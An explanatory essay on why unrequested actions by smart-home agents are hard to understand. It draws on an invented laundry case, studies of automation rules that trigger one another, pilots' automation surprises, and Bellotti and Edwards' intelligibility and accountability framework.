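# Intelligibility and accountability in smart homes that act without being asked

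## What is a smart-home agent, and what does it do without being asked?

A smart home is a home whose lights, heating, locks and appliances connect to a network, so that software can read their state and operate them. American households had an average of 21 connected devices in 2025, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

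A sensor measures something about the home or the people in it and reports the result as data, such as the temperature of a room, movement in a hallway, whether a door is open or how much current a socket is drawing. An actuator changes something physical when it receives a command. Examples include the relay that switches a heater, the motor that turns a bolt and the valve that lets water into a washing machine. Many products combine sensing with control. In October 2026 Amazon (2026) announced a version of its small Echo Dot speaker with a built-in hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats, and a larger Echo Studio speaker with a camera that lets the company's Alexa assistant recognise objects in the room.

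A context-aware system changes its behaviour according to what it senses or infers about people and their surroundings. No sensor directly measures whether a home is empty, for example, so the software infers it when motion detectors have been quiet for an hour and phones have dropped off the Wi-Fi. This inference will sometimes be wrong, such as when someone is asleep on the sofa and their phone's battery is flat.

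A smart-home agent is software that senses conditions in a home and operates devices there on someone's behalf. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both a two-line script and a large language model. Calling the software an "agent" does not imply that it has a mind.

An unrequested action is a device operation that no person asked for at the time. If someone says "lights off" and the lights go off, the action is requested. A porch light coming on at dusk because of a rule someone set up last winter is an unrequested action, even though a member of the household once asked for it in a general way. Suggestions and alerts don't count because they don't operate anything. Work that a person requests but doesn't supervise doesn't count either. Amazon (2025) gave such an example when introducing its language-model assistant Alexa+, which can find someone on the web to repair a broken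 oven, arrange the visit and report back, with "no need to supervise or intervene".

### Where unrequested actions come from

The oldest and simplest source of unrequested actions is a trigger-action rule, which takes the form "if this condition holds, do that". In the Google Home app's editor, for example, an automation consists of starters, conditions and actions (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*). The starter is the event that triggers the rule, a condition is a further test that must pass, and the action is what the device then does. A household might have a rule with movement in the hall as its starter, "after sunset" as its condition and the hall light coming on as its action. The rule involves no guess about what anyone wants, and the same readings produce the same action every night. A person wrote the rule, though not necessarily someone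 who lives there. Yu and colleagues describe services that let users share rules, which vary in quality.

With a learned schedule, the software finds regularities in sensor and device logs and acts on them, without anyone stating a rule. If a family turns the heating down at about half past eight on weekdays as they leave the house, after some weeks the thermostat starts turning it down by itself. On a public holiday, the house then goes cold with everyone in it. Google's Nest thermostat is the familiar product of this type. Yu and colleagues say that methods for inferring routines from logs often fail to capture what the user intended. A log records what people did and when, but not why, so turning the heating down because the house will be empty looks the same in the data as turning it down because the sun has come out.

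The newest source is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can produce both sentences and device commands. One example is IoTGPT, a system built by Yu and colleagues. When someone says "make the bedroom ready for sleep", the software fetches the list of devices in the home, and the model breaks the instruction into subtasks: adjust the air conditioner, set the humidifier, and dim the sleep light. It turns each subtask into commands with blanks for the settings, then fills the blanks using the person's stored preferences, or cautious defaults if there are none. The person can review and change the plan before anything runs.

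The model drew on its general knowledge to come up with the idea of using a humidifier in that bedroom. Nobody there had written a rule about humidifiers, and the model didn't need a log showing a habit of using one. This makes such an agent flexible, but it can also cause errors, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next. Yu and colleagues note that a model may propose lowering the blinds in a home that has no motorised blinds, or set an air conditioner to a mode it doesn't have.

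IoTGPT starts from an instruction, so its immediate actions are requested. An action is unrequested when something other than a person, such as a clock or a sensor reading, triggers the model. Suppose an agent has a standing instruction to keep a flat comfortable, and every fifteen minutes the software passes the latest readings to the model. One afternoon the bedroom is at 27 degrees and the air outside is cooler, so the model picks the command that opens the window, although nobody asked for that and the standing instruction doesn't mention it.

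Real systems mix these sources. With Google's "Help me create" feature, a user types a description and the app drafts an automation for the user to adjust and save. A model helps to write the automation, but once saved it can run like any other rule. Since May 2026, Google has also let people with compatible cameras trigger an automation with a plain description of something the camera might see. Its release notes give the examples "Raccoon near trash bin" and "Car door left open". Here a person writes the rule, and a model determines each time whether the trigger has occurred. If the model mistakes a neighbour's cat for a raccoon, the sprinkler can come on even though the rule ran as written.

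In November, Google Home gained early-access tools that let personal AI agents create and update household automations, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026). An agent could write a rule that switches something on a week later, when the owner may have forgotten the conversation that led to it.

### What Gemini for Home and Alexa+ do unprompted

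The two most relevant assistants here are Google's Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+, which both run on large language models. Gemini for Home is replacing the older Google Assistant, which Google will retire from smart-home devices in August 2027 (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*). Amazon offers Alexa+ to everyone in the United States and Canada and, in early access, in eight other countries.

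Most of what either assistant does is still in response to speech. The late-November update to Gemini for Home largely focused on carrying out common commands faster and remembering which lights the conversation had been about. The model also makes choices when it interprets a request. Google's *Gemini for Home* gives the example of a person upstairs who says they are about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove, and the assistant infers that they mean the kitchen downstairs. When several devices fit a request, Gemini can now ask the user instead of picking one. A smaller part of Google's offering acts without a request.

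Without being asked, a smart-home agent mostly runs automations that somebody in the household has set up, including those triggered by cameras. Nest thermostats also adjust heating and cooling automatically. One setting accounts for the outdoor temperature, and in May 2026 Google added a one-tap control that pauses it without changing the long-term automatic settings.

Much of the rest of what looks like initiative is advice. Droid Life (2026) reproduced Google's July notes on "suggested automations", which are ready-made ideas for security, morning routines or saving energy that appear in the app for the user to adopt. Tom's Guide's *I just found 7 hidden Google Home features powered by AI* describes suggestions based on the household's own habits, such as turning certain lights off at bedtime, which the user can ignore or decline. Google's thermostats also recommend schedules. In the autumn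 update, some Nest thermostats gained warnings of possible faults in a heat pump or an air-conditioning compressor (Kellen, 2026, *Google Home Rolls Out Huge Fall 2026 Update*). The owner gets a message and perhaps an option to contact an installer, but the thermostat does not book one itself.

Amazon's Hunches feature, introduced in the United States in 2018, at first only suggested actions. According to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*, if someone said "Goodnight" with a lamp still on, Alexa would offer to turn it off and wait for them to agree. Amazon then made the agreement optional. Its notice to device makers, *Coming Soon* (2020), explained that Alexa could form hunches from customers' usage patterns, and would be able to turn off lights left on by accident or start a robot vacuum on a hunch that the house was empty.

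The two modes, suggesting and acting, still coexist but have different defaults. According to Amazon's undated help page *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*, the feature is on by default, and its suggestions have a separate switch. Alexa operates devices on a hunch only after the customer turns on automatic actions, and may then switch lights while the customer is away or asleep. The companion page, *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*, lists separate switches for lights, plugs and groups of devices. Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches* adds the thermostat, which Alexa will adjust, once someone has set this up, when it infers that the household is asleep or out. These pages cover Alexa and do not mention Alexa+, so some details may not apply to the new assistant.

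Amazon's own examples of "proactive" behaviour by Alexa+ are more modest than the word suggests: a tip to leave early because traffic is heavy, and a message that a gift the customer had in mind is on sale. Customers can also build routines by voice, and those set off by a time or an event are trigger-action rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, goes further and describes an assistant that can learn patterns of the home, for instance by starting a morning routine when it recognises a particular person. The description is promotional and leaves unclear how much of that routine the person would have set up beforehand.

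In 2022 Amazon said that Alexa initiated more than 30 per cent of smart-home interactions without the customer saying anything. The figure combines Hunches with routines and Guard, a home-monitoring feature, so a lamp on a timer may count as much as a guess about whether anyone is awake. It is therefore a poor guide to how often the software makes a decision.

In late 2026, when a Google or Amazon home acts without being asked, it is usually because someone wrote a rule or turned on a setting. That person is often one of several people in the household.

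### The laundry example

Once devices operate themselves, the people around them will want explanations and sometimes compensation, so it helps to distinguish three terms. Intelligibility is a system's ability to show people what information it has, how it got that information and what it is doing in response. Accountability means having to explain, on demand, what was done and why. In a home, the residents are entitled to demand this explanation, and both the company that supplies the agent and any household member who set it up owe it to them. Responsibility means bearing the blame or the cost of an outcome. Accountability and responsibility can fall to different parties. After a kitchen flood, for example, the manufacturer might explain in detail what happened while an insurer pays for the floor.

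The following case is invented. It is similar to a vacuum that starts when the house seems empty, except that a washing machine can ruin the clothes inside it.

A woman goes out and leaves her washing machine loaded. Her smart-home agent can start it. Electricity is cheap from 14:00 to 16:00, and nobody is home. The agent estimates a 0.8 probability that she wants the wash done, and it starts the machine at 14:10. When she comes back at 18:30, she finds that a wool jumper has shrunk.

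The 0.8 means that, if the agent's estimates are sound, she would be glad of the wash on about eight out of ten afternoons like this one and not want it on the rest. It is an estimate of whether she wants the wash as a whole, not of whether everything in the drum can survive one. It could be based on the days and hours when she has done her washing before, or on a language model's inference from a full drum and a low price, and she can't tell which by looking at the machine.

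She stands in front of it with the jumper in her hand and wants to know what happened, why, and how she could have stopped it.

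## Why is an unrequested action hard to make sense of?

If the woman had started the wash herself, the shrunken jumper would have annoyed her but not puzzled her. She would have known which programme she had picked and when, and would soon have worked out that the wash was too warm for wool. A person learns a good deal from giving a machine a command, and has none of that knowledge when the machine starts by itself.

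### Five questions that a command mostly answers

*Making Sense of Sensing Systems* (2002), by Bellotti, Back and colleagues at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, sets out five questions for designers about what a person needs to know to get something done with a machine. The researchers drew on sociologists' studies of how people in conversation catch each other's attention, check that the other person follows, and repair misunderstandings. Desktop computers had long had standard answers to the same problems, such as the flashing cursor and the undo command, but systems that sense speech, gesture or location had none. The table below applies the five questions to the laundry example.

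| Question | She presses start | The agent starts the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Address: how do I direct a command at this device and not another? | Her hand is on the machine | She directed nothing at it |
| Attention: how do I know it is ready and attending to me? | The panel lights up | She had no reason to check |
| Action: how do I get it to do what I mean, to the thing I mean? | She chooses the load and the programme | The agent chose, and she doesn't know what |
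| Alignment: how do I know it is doing, or has done, the right thing? | She hears water and sees the display | Nobody is there to hear or look |
| Accident: how do I avoid or correct a mistake? | She can stop it when she remembers the jumper | Nobody is there to stop it |

A person settles the first three questions by giving a command. Even if she settles them wrongly, for example by pressing the wrong button, she can look back at what she did. When the agent starts by itself, she has no action of her own to look back on.

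In one sense she did address the agent by going out, because the software treated the empty house as an input. Bellotti and colleagues worried about similar accidents, but their example was someone who sets something off by getting too close to a sensor. That person can step back, but people can't avoid leaving the house, and nothing at the front door indicates that leaving counts as a signal.

The last two questions depend on somebody being present. According to the paper, systems rarely take the initiative. Its example is AutoFormat in Microsoft Word, which reformats text while a person types, so the writer sees the change as it happens and can undo it. The researchers also point out that people can correct a mistake only if they see it in time. The five questions come from reasoning about prototypes, not from an experiment, so they show what is missing at 14:10 but don't measure how often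 people get confused.

### One effect, many possible origins

All the woman knows is that the machine ran. Any of these could be the reason:

- She, or whoever set up the agent, once wrote a rule to start the washing machine when electricity is cheap and nobody is home, and has forgotten it.
- The software learned a habit from her past washing.
- A language model inferred that she would want the wash done.
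- Another resident started it, perhaps by phone from work.
- A company changed something, for instance through an update that altered a default.
- Something failed, such as a sensor or a relay.
- An intruder sent the command, over the internet or from inside the house.

The right response depends on the origin. She might need to delete a rule, correct a schedule, talk to her partner or change a password. If she guesses wrong, she may remove a harmless rule and come home to another unexpected wash next week.

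Devices often keep logs, but these may not show why a device acted. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the activity logs of several home platforms. One platform, Iris, recorded that a camera detected motion at 11:13 and a light came on at 11:14, but it stored no link between the two events, so nobody could tell from the log whether the motion had caused the light to come on. The researchers wanted to trace attacks, but they note that a buggy app or a wrong setting can be just as far removed from the visible symptom it causes.

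People often need help to find out why automation rules they wrote themselves misbehave. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) examined 190 questions from people configuring home automations, and 129 of them (68 per cent) were requests for help with debugging. People post questions when they are stuck, so this figure doesn't measure how often automations fail.

When a language model controls the home, there may be no rule for the owner to inspect. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of home agents built on such models, includes a prompt with instructions to act directly when the context points to a single device, function and setting. The prompt also forbids the model to reveal its internal reasoning to the user. The prompt covers replies to requests, and hiding the raw reasoning keeps those replies short. If an agent with this design also acted unasked, the owner could be told what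 it had done but be unable to see the inference behind it.

### Rules that set off other rules

So far each effect has had a single origin, but rules can also trigger one another. Gallo, Maenza and colleagues, who build tools for explaining home automations, give the example of a rule that airs the house and unexpectedly sets off the heating. Suppose the first rule opens a window when the air is stale. Cold air comes in, the temperature drops below 19 degrees, and a second rule turns on the boiler. Both rules have worked as written, but the boiler is now running with the window open. Someone who looks up the heating rule will learn that the room was cold, but not that another rule made it cold by opening the window.

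Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, use the term "covert rule" for the combined effect of two rules when the first rule's action triggers the second and the conditions of both can hold at the same time. In their example, one rule turns on the television when the owner sends a voice message on a Thursday. Another opens the window when the television comes on, provided the temperature is above 30 degrees. Together they make a voice message open the window on a hot Thursday, although nobody wrote a rule to do that. Because the conditions have to coincide, such a combination can go unnoticed for a long time.

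The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of rules. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) describes data from one owner's home with 85 devices and nearly 70 automation rules, and notes that several residents may each add rules. Seventy rules make 4,830 ordered pairs in which one rule might trigger another. Most of those pairs can't interact, but someone trying to explain an unrequested action has to know which ones can.

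An unrequested action can result from an interaction between rules, which reading them one at a time won't reveal. *SHACR* (2026) describes a flat with three rules at its entrance, none of which looks wrong on its own. One of them leads to movement in front of the motion sensor that another rule uses to detect whether somebody is present, and the flat ends up unsecured.

Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, tested this in a real house. They installed 39 popular automation apps to run 14 devices and six sensors, and built software that models how each device affects the rooms around it. The software predicted 16 interactions that broke the team's safety policies, and all 16 occurred when the researchers repeated them in the house. One app started a robot vacuum when the owner left. The vacuum moved past a motion sensor, which triggered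 apps that unlocked a door, switched on the heater, a light and the television, and called the owner.

Three earlier analysis tools did much worse, and the better two would each have found only two of the 16. Two of the three had no way to take account of an app's purpose, such as unlocking the door for a person but not for a vacuum. The third monitored sensor readings as the home ran but couldn't identify which device had caused them. Because the team chose and combined the apps, the study shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary homes.

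In one confirmed case, the combined noise of a washing machine, a dryer and an air conditioner tripped a sound sensor, which switched on lights and the television and called the user. After the researchers moved the sensor closer, the washing machine was loud enough to trip it on its own. In a house like that, the woman with the ruined jumper might also find the television on and a missed call on her phone, and she would have little reason to connect either with the laundry.

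### Long delays and an absent owner

People usually link a cause to an effect because one follows soon after the other. When someone flips a switch and the light comes on, nothing needs explaining. In the laundry example, the woman sees the result four hours and twenty minutes after the machine starts, and the real cause may be much older, such as a habit the agent learned over weeks of washing or a rule someone wrote last winter.

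Timing causes trouble even when people can read the rule. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports an online study in which 153 participants read ready-made rules and predicted what each would do. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, which covered timing, the order of events and mistaken expectations. For most classes, the bug made the rule's behaviour harder to predict. Unlike the participants, a resident trying to explain a cold bedroom also has to work out which rule to look at and remember what happened the previous month.

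A person who is away when devices act sees none of the sequence of events. In another experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote two apps that controlled the same window when the television came on. One opened it if it was hot and the other closed it if it was raining, so on a hot, wet day they conflicted. Running them together produced four different outcomes: the window's switch went on, went off, went on and then off, or went off and then on. Someone in the room could have told these apart, but someone who came home later would have seen only whether the switch was on or off. If it was off, she couldn't have known whether the window had been open in the rain.

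The woman is in the same position. The wet laundry is compatible with one wash at 14:10, with two washes, or with a wash that stopped halfway and resumed. The circumstances that led to the action also no longer hold. The cheap electricity period ended at 16:00, and the house was empty only until she walked in. If she opens the app to see what the agent is sensing now, she will find expensive electricity and an occupied home, which are reasons not to start a wash.

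She can still investigate. According to *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), people who run open-source home systems have to click through the interface to find which devices changed state and decipher error logs. The paper proposes using language-model agents to help with this. The agents may well speed up reading the logs, but they can't recover a cause that no device recorded.

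### What pilots ask about automated aircraft

Airline pilots faced this problem decades ago, when computers took over much of the routine control of a flight. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots generally liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. In the surveys, more than half of the pilots with over a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them.

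In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on their own simulator studies, incident reports and conversations with crews. They extended a list by Wiener and paraphrased what pilots asked when the automation did something unexpected: what is it doing now, what will it do next, why did it do this, and how do I stop it? The woman at the washing machine has nearly the same questions, but about something that has already happened.

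Pilots seldom discovered the misunderstanding from their displays. They generally noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, which could leave too little time to recover. Someone who finds a shrunken jumper likewise learns of the problem too late to prevent it.

Pilots and residents are only partly comparable. Pilots train for the job, sit in front of the instruments and usually have a colleague beside them. Woods and Sarter credit this expertise with keeping most surprises from becoming accidents, and one training manager told them that the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Residents get no such training, and the person affected may not be in the building. But a resident rarely has to understand a heater within seconds, and most mistakes in a home are far less dangerous. The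 aviation studies therefore support the claim that capable people lose track of automation that acts by itself, but they don't show how often this happens with household appliances.

Familiarity did not solve the problem either. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline about ten years after Wiener's work and found attitudes remarkably similar to those he had recorded. Pilots grew more comfortable with automation as they gained experience, though a pilot can be comfortable with a system without understanding it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, put part of the duty on designers. Under *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, an automated system should keep its user informed of its "operating mode, intent, function, and output". Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still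 described automation surprises as a significant safety concern.

### Why an ordinary thermostat puzzles nobody

Unrequested action does not seem to be confusing in itself. A basic thermostat switches the boiler on and off all day without being asked, often in an empty house, and hardly anyone demands an explanation.

Woods and Sarter found that automation surprises were most likely when three conditions held: the system acted without an instruction immediately before, its users had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Only the first applies to the old thermostat. Its owner knows the whole rule, which is to heat when the room is colder than the number on the dial. The owner can also read the dial, feel whether the radiator is warm, and turn the dial to change the result. A wrong setting wastes a little gas and causes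 an hour of discomfort.

The thermostat becomes puzzling too if those conditions change. If a second resident can adjust it by phone, a person looking at the number on the wall can no longer be sure who set it. If it is connected to the window rule, the boiler comes on because of something elsewhere in the house. If it learns a schedule, the owner no longer knows the rule it follows; people living with the Nest reported confusion.

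An unrequested action is hard to explain when several causes are possible and the person has missed the events that would have told them apart. Absence and delay alone need not make it hard. Someone who returns to a warm house after eight hours away can explain the warmth if only one simple rule could have produced it. Similarly, if the woman had set her washing machine to run at 14:10 every weekday, and nothing and nobody else could start it, she would still have lost the jumper, but she would have known why before she opened the machine.

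## What does the intelligibility and accountability framework ask of a system?

*Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), by Victoria Bellotti and her Xerox colleague Keith Edwards, argues that software cannot judge human situations well enough to act alone on people's behalf, so it should give people what they need to decide for themselves. A central example is the ordinary thermostat, which people understand easily. Bellotti also helped write the five questions about address, attention, action, alignment and accident. The paper replies to an article in the same journal issue that proposed building context-aware systems out of reusable parts.

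### The component design

In *A Conceptual Framework and a Toolkit for Supporting the Rapid Prototyping*, Dey, Abowd and Salber wanted to save programmers from wiring sensors directly into each application. That code was slow to write, and other programs could rarely share the sensor. Graphical interfaces had already solved a similar problem by letting programmers put a menu on the screen without caring whether the user points with a mouse or a pen.

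They defined context as any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. Five kinds of component handle it:

- A context widget collects data from a sensor and passes it on in a standard form.
- An interpreter turns data into something more abstract, such as map coordinates into a street name.
- An aggregator gathers what the other components have on one person, place or thing.
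- A service carries out an action, such as turning on a light.
- A discoverer keeps a register of the components that are running.

One example is an office system that forwards phone calls. A sensor on the wall picks up the number of a badge someone is wearing. A widget uses an interpreter to turn the number into a name, and that person's aggregator stores the location. The application uses the stored location to look up the nearest telephone, so its programmer doesn't have to handle infrared signals.

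A programmer could build the laundry agent the same way. One widget would report which phones are on the Wi-Fi and another would report movement. An interpreter would infer "nobody home" from an hour without movement and two missing phones. The application would combine that with the price of electricity and call the service that starts the machine. It would receive only the interpreter's conclusion, without the sensor readings used to reach it.

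Dey and colleagues concentrated on context that sensors can detect in a physical environment, but some of their examples go well beyond temperature and location. A "Meeting" widget might assume that a meeting is starting when two or more people are in a room. They also imagined an application that responds when somebody is happy, in the kitchen and making dinner.

### What sensors miss about people

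Bellotti and Edwards doubted that designers could represent human and social context reliably enough for a machine to act on it. In their example, a person is dictating a document in a context-aware building when someone elsewhere asks the system to find that person and open a line. Whether the system should connect the call depends on factors such as who is calling, whether the document is a resignation letter, and whether the person dictating is wearing a suit, a robe or nothing.

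People improvise, in their view, and act on dislikes, moods and misunderstandings that no designer can list beforehand. Machines do well where engineers can specify the operating conditions. Even then, the engineering is hard. The Boeing 777, which can more or less fly itself, took four years of work by 10,000 people in 238 teams. A living room has fewer instruments than an airliner, and its occupants are far less predictable.

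A second person makes the problem worse. Software can detect that people are together and perhaps that they are talking, but it can't tell a speech from an embarrassing outburst. Dey's group imagined colleagues sharing notes at a conference, but Bellotti and Edwards had found in their own research that many people were uneasy about this. They also describe a system at Apple that played sounds when someone opened a shared folder on another person's computer. Some owners who had shared their folders willingly were still disturbed to hear how often strangers opened them.

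The two sides agreed more than the tone of the reply suggests. Dey and colleagues conceded that sensors cannot automatically detect most context in the real world, and they listed ambiguous sensor data as a problem for further research. The two sides disagreed about what to do when sensors miss context. Dey's group would have applications rely on people to supply the missing information. Bellotti and Edwards replied that people forget to keep such information up to date, even when it is as simple as whose calls they will accept, and wanted the person to make the decision instead.

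### The thermostat argument

An air conditioner can measure the temperature of a room, but it can't determine whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it. A woman who has just come back from a jog may find her usual setting stifling, and one of two people sharing a house may keep turning the heat up while the other turns it down. So manufacturers put the control within reach and leave the judgement to the people in the room.

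The thermostat also shows its target temperature. The resident knows roughly how the system works, so if the target is sensible but the room is sweltering, she can work out that the cooling has failed.

Bellotti and Edwards then take these things away one at a time. Suppose the thermostat doesn't display its setting, or the resident doesn't know where it is, or even that it exists. The equipment might still work perfectly from an engineer's point of view, but it would be much harder to live with. They argue that the component design risks a similar effect because it cuts an application off from its own inferences. An application that receives only "nobody home" can't show the woman that this was inferred from a quiet hallway and two missing phones. To give her that account, a designer would have to alter the widgets and interpreters, which loses some of the benefit of reusable parts.

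This criticism is partly unfair. By default a widget hides the details of its sensor from the application, but Dey and colleagues specify that the application can request them, including the sensor's type, resolution and accuracy. A careful programmer could therefore trace "nobody home" back to the hardware, but one in a hurry would accept the default, and the woman would get no explanation. The listed details also describe sensors, so they don't explain how an interpreter reached its conclusion. However, the component design requires widgets to keep a complete history of what they sense, which the woman needs at 18:30 and a thermostat's display doesn't provide.

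### The two definitions

Bellotti and Edwards define intelligibility as a requirement on systems that act on what they infer about the context. Such systems must be able to show people "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". In the laundry example, the agent would have to show that it had classed the house as empty, that it had inferred this from phones and motion detectors, and that it was running a wash as a result.

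The framework uses "accountability" in a narrower sense than the word suggests, to mean that users are accountable to one another. Systems "must enforce user accountability" whenever they draw conclusions about a social situation and use them to "mediate user actions that impact others". They must ensure that nobody can affect other people through them unseen.

When someone turns up the heating in a shared room, the others can see who did it, and that person knows they can see. If someone turns it up over a network, the room gets warmer, but the people in it may not be able to tell who did it, or even that anyone did. People restrain themselves partly because others can see them, and they can respect other people's intentions only if they can perceive those intentions. The essay mentions that telephone companies introduced caller ID to remedy a similar problem.

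The essay is not fully consistent about who or what must be accountable. One heading says that context-aware systems must be accountable "and so must their users", and the conclusion refers to the accountability of "the system itself". Later writers often apply the term to the system, which complicates the question of who answers for it. The formal 2001 definition covers a household member who sets up an agent that affects the others, but not the company that supplies the agent.

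Suppose the woman's partner set up the laundry agent from his phone. He owes her an account, and the system should let her see that he set it up. If she lives alone and has forgotten that she set it up herself, she still needs intelligibility, but accountability in this sense doesn't arise because she has affected nobody else.

### The four principles

Bellotti and Edwards turn the two requirements into four principles. They say a designer may drop one, for example because it slows the system down, but should do so deliberately.

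**Inform people of what the system can do and how it currently understands the situation.** A room has walls and a door, so people know when they have entered it and roughly how to behave there, but a sensor network covers an area with no visible edge. When a system detects someone's phone, it should tell that person that they have entered its area and what this means. For the woman with the washing machine, a small display by the front door would show that the house will count as empty once she leaves and that the loaded machine may start.

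**A system should give feedback before, during and after an action.** Feedforward is information given beforehand about what an action will do. Desktop computers provide it with a flashing cursor or a dialog box before a potentially irreversible operation. A progress bar gives feedback during the action, and a file that appears in its new folder confirms the result. The agent could send a message at 13:50 with the programme, temperature and start time, show the minutes remaining while the machine runs, and leave a notice when it finishes.

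The essay phrases feedforward as the user's question "What will happen if I do this?", which assumes that the user is about to do something. When the home is about to act without being asked, she isn't about to do anything, so the useful question is "What will happen if I do nothing?"

PEPYS, a system at the EuroPARC laboratory, recorded what people were doing and made inferences about it that were often wrong, and it gave them no feedback. One of the framework's two authors took part in its evaluation and was surprised to learn that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it.

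**The system should disclose who is acting and what they have done.** In the laundry example, the woman could see whether somebody had started the machine at home or by phone, or who had written the rule that started it. But if the home attaches a name to every action, residents can also monitor each other. The framework calls for systems to enforce disclosure, but also for people to control how much of their identity they reveal and to remain anonymous in some settings. It allows for the different standards that communities will need for access to data and people, which leaves a couple to settle the conflict themselves.

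The system should **give people control** over its actions and over other users' actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict. The woman should be able to stop the wash and have some say over a rule her partner wrote that makes the system wash her clothes.

### What the system has to represent

To follow these principles, the software must have information about people and their situation. Bellotti and Edwards list ten such "human-salient details", which the table applies to the laundry example.

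| Detail | In the laundry example |
|---|---|
| Identity, including roles | Who lives there, and who may start the machine |
| Arrival, or the start of a situation | The house begins to count as empty |
| Presence | Whether someone is in fact asleep upstairs |
| Departure, or the end of a situation | She comes home, and the house no longer counts as empty |
| Status and availability | Whether she can answer a message at 13:50 |
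| Capture of information | Detectors and the Wi-Fi router register that she left |
| Construction of information | Past washes become an estimate of 0.8 |
| Access to information | Whether her partner or the company can see when she was out |
| Purpose | Occupancy data collected for the heating now also starts the laundry |
| Type of situation and its social rules | Whether flatmates leave each other's washing alone |

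The ten details concern people and the information about them, because they grew out of a privacy framework that Bellotti published with a colleague in 1993. A system could display all ten correctly and still shrink a wool jumper, because an agent that operates machines also needs to represent physical facts, such as what is in the washing machine and what hot water does to it.

### Three grades of control

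Bellotti and Edwards argue that control depends on how easily people can get the outcome they want, and that this needn't involve constant intervention. A system that defers to people therefore needn't leave them to do everything themselves or pester them with questions until they switch it off. Bellotti and Edwards give the example of Microsoft Word's automatic corrections, which most people they knew often found infuriating, largely because the changes were so hard to stop or put right.

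They match the kind of control to the amount of doubt about what the person wants:

- With only slight doubt, the system may act, but it must offer an effective way to correct the result.
- With significant doubt, the person must be able to confirm the action before it happens.
- With no real basis for an inference, the system should offer a choice of actions.

The essay sets no numerical boundary between slight and significant doubt. The agent's confidence of 0.8 leaves a one-in-five chance that it is wrong, which is hard to call slight when it is handling someone's clothes. On that reading, the agent should have messaged the woman before 14:10 and waited for her to agree. The essay doesn't discuss what to do if she never replies. Leaving the machine off seems closest to its idea of deferring to the user, and she would have missed only a little cheap electricity. In the agent's first week,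 with a full drum and no record of her habits, it should have offered her the choice of washing now, washing that evening, or leaving it.

Suppose the estimate had been 0.98. The doubt would be slight, so the agent could start the machine and let her correct any mistake afterwards. That works for a formatting change in Word, which a person can undo, but not for a wash that shrinks a jumper. The three grades depend only on doubt, not on how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could reverse it. The paper mentions the dialog boxes that appear before irreversible operations, but it doesn't build that precaution into the grades. Later methods weigh the harm a wrong action would do against the nuisance of an interruption.

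### Reasoning and anecdote

The essay reports no experiment. Its evidence is the incidents at Apple and EuroPARC, the authors' unpublished findings about note-sharing, for which they give no figures, and complaints about Word from people they knew. The incidents show that hidden sensing and access can upset people, but not how many people mind or whether a system that followed the four principles would have upset them less. The thermostat thought experiment makes a good case that a hidden control is harder to use, but it doesn't measure how much information a person needs before a system becomes usable.

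Most of the examples also come from offices and conferences, among colleagues who know a good deal about computers. But in the same year, *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing* (Edwards and Grinter, 2001) set out seven challenges for smart homes, social and pragmatic as well as technical.

Bellotti and Edwards's strongest claim is that systems cannot be trusted to act on behalf of users, because nobody can predict human activity deterministically. This is in tension with their first grade of control, which lets a system act for users when doubt is slight. An agent can be useful without being certain, just as a friend can help by putting the kettle on without asking. The more defensible claim, which supports most of the practical advice, is that a system will sometimes be wrong about people and must be able to hand the decision back.

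### The reply from the component side

Within two years the critics and Dey were writing together. Their paper *Stuck in the Middle* (Edwards, Bellotti and colleagues, 2003) observed that users never see the software on which applications run, although it largely determines what those applications can offer. Apple's Toolbox for the Macintosh, for example, made standard scrollbars and dialog boxes so easy to create that developers had little reason to try anything else. By the same logic, explanations will be much more common in smart homes if the toolkit supplies the reasons behind an inference than if each programmer has to find them.

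The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the 2001 advice. If a toolkit lacks something that applications need, developers may modify its internals without understanding the consequences, but a toolkit that tries to anticipate every need becomes bloated and hard to maintain. Edwards and colleagues recommend building a small core and testing it before adding more. This leaves open whether support for explanations belongs in the core.

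Dey and Newberger built support for intelligibility and control into the toolkit used to make context-aware applications. Their publications page, *The Context Toolkit*, lists an Intel research report they wrote on helping designers monitor and control context, numbered as a 2003 report. A later paper, *Support for context-aware intelligibility and control* (2009), developed this work. In it, they acknowledged that existing toolkits gave no general support for either intelligibility or control, and noted that people often create the sensors and learning systems long before anyone designs the application's interface. They added a component called a Situation, which exposes the application's logic in a structured form.

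A Situation contains a rule and finds the sensors that the rule needs. It gives the interface designer access to the rule's sources of information, the values in it that a person may change, and a notification whenever those values change or an action runs. With the laundry rule in a Situation, a designer could build a screen that lists price, drum and occupancy as the conditions, shows their current values, and lets the woman lower the price at which the machine may start, all without having to open up any widgets. This addresses much of the complaint about hidden inferences and keeps the reusable parts.

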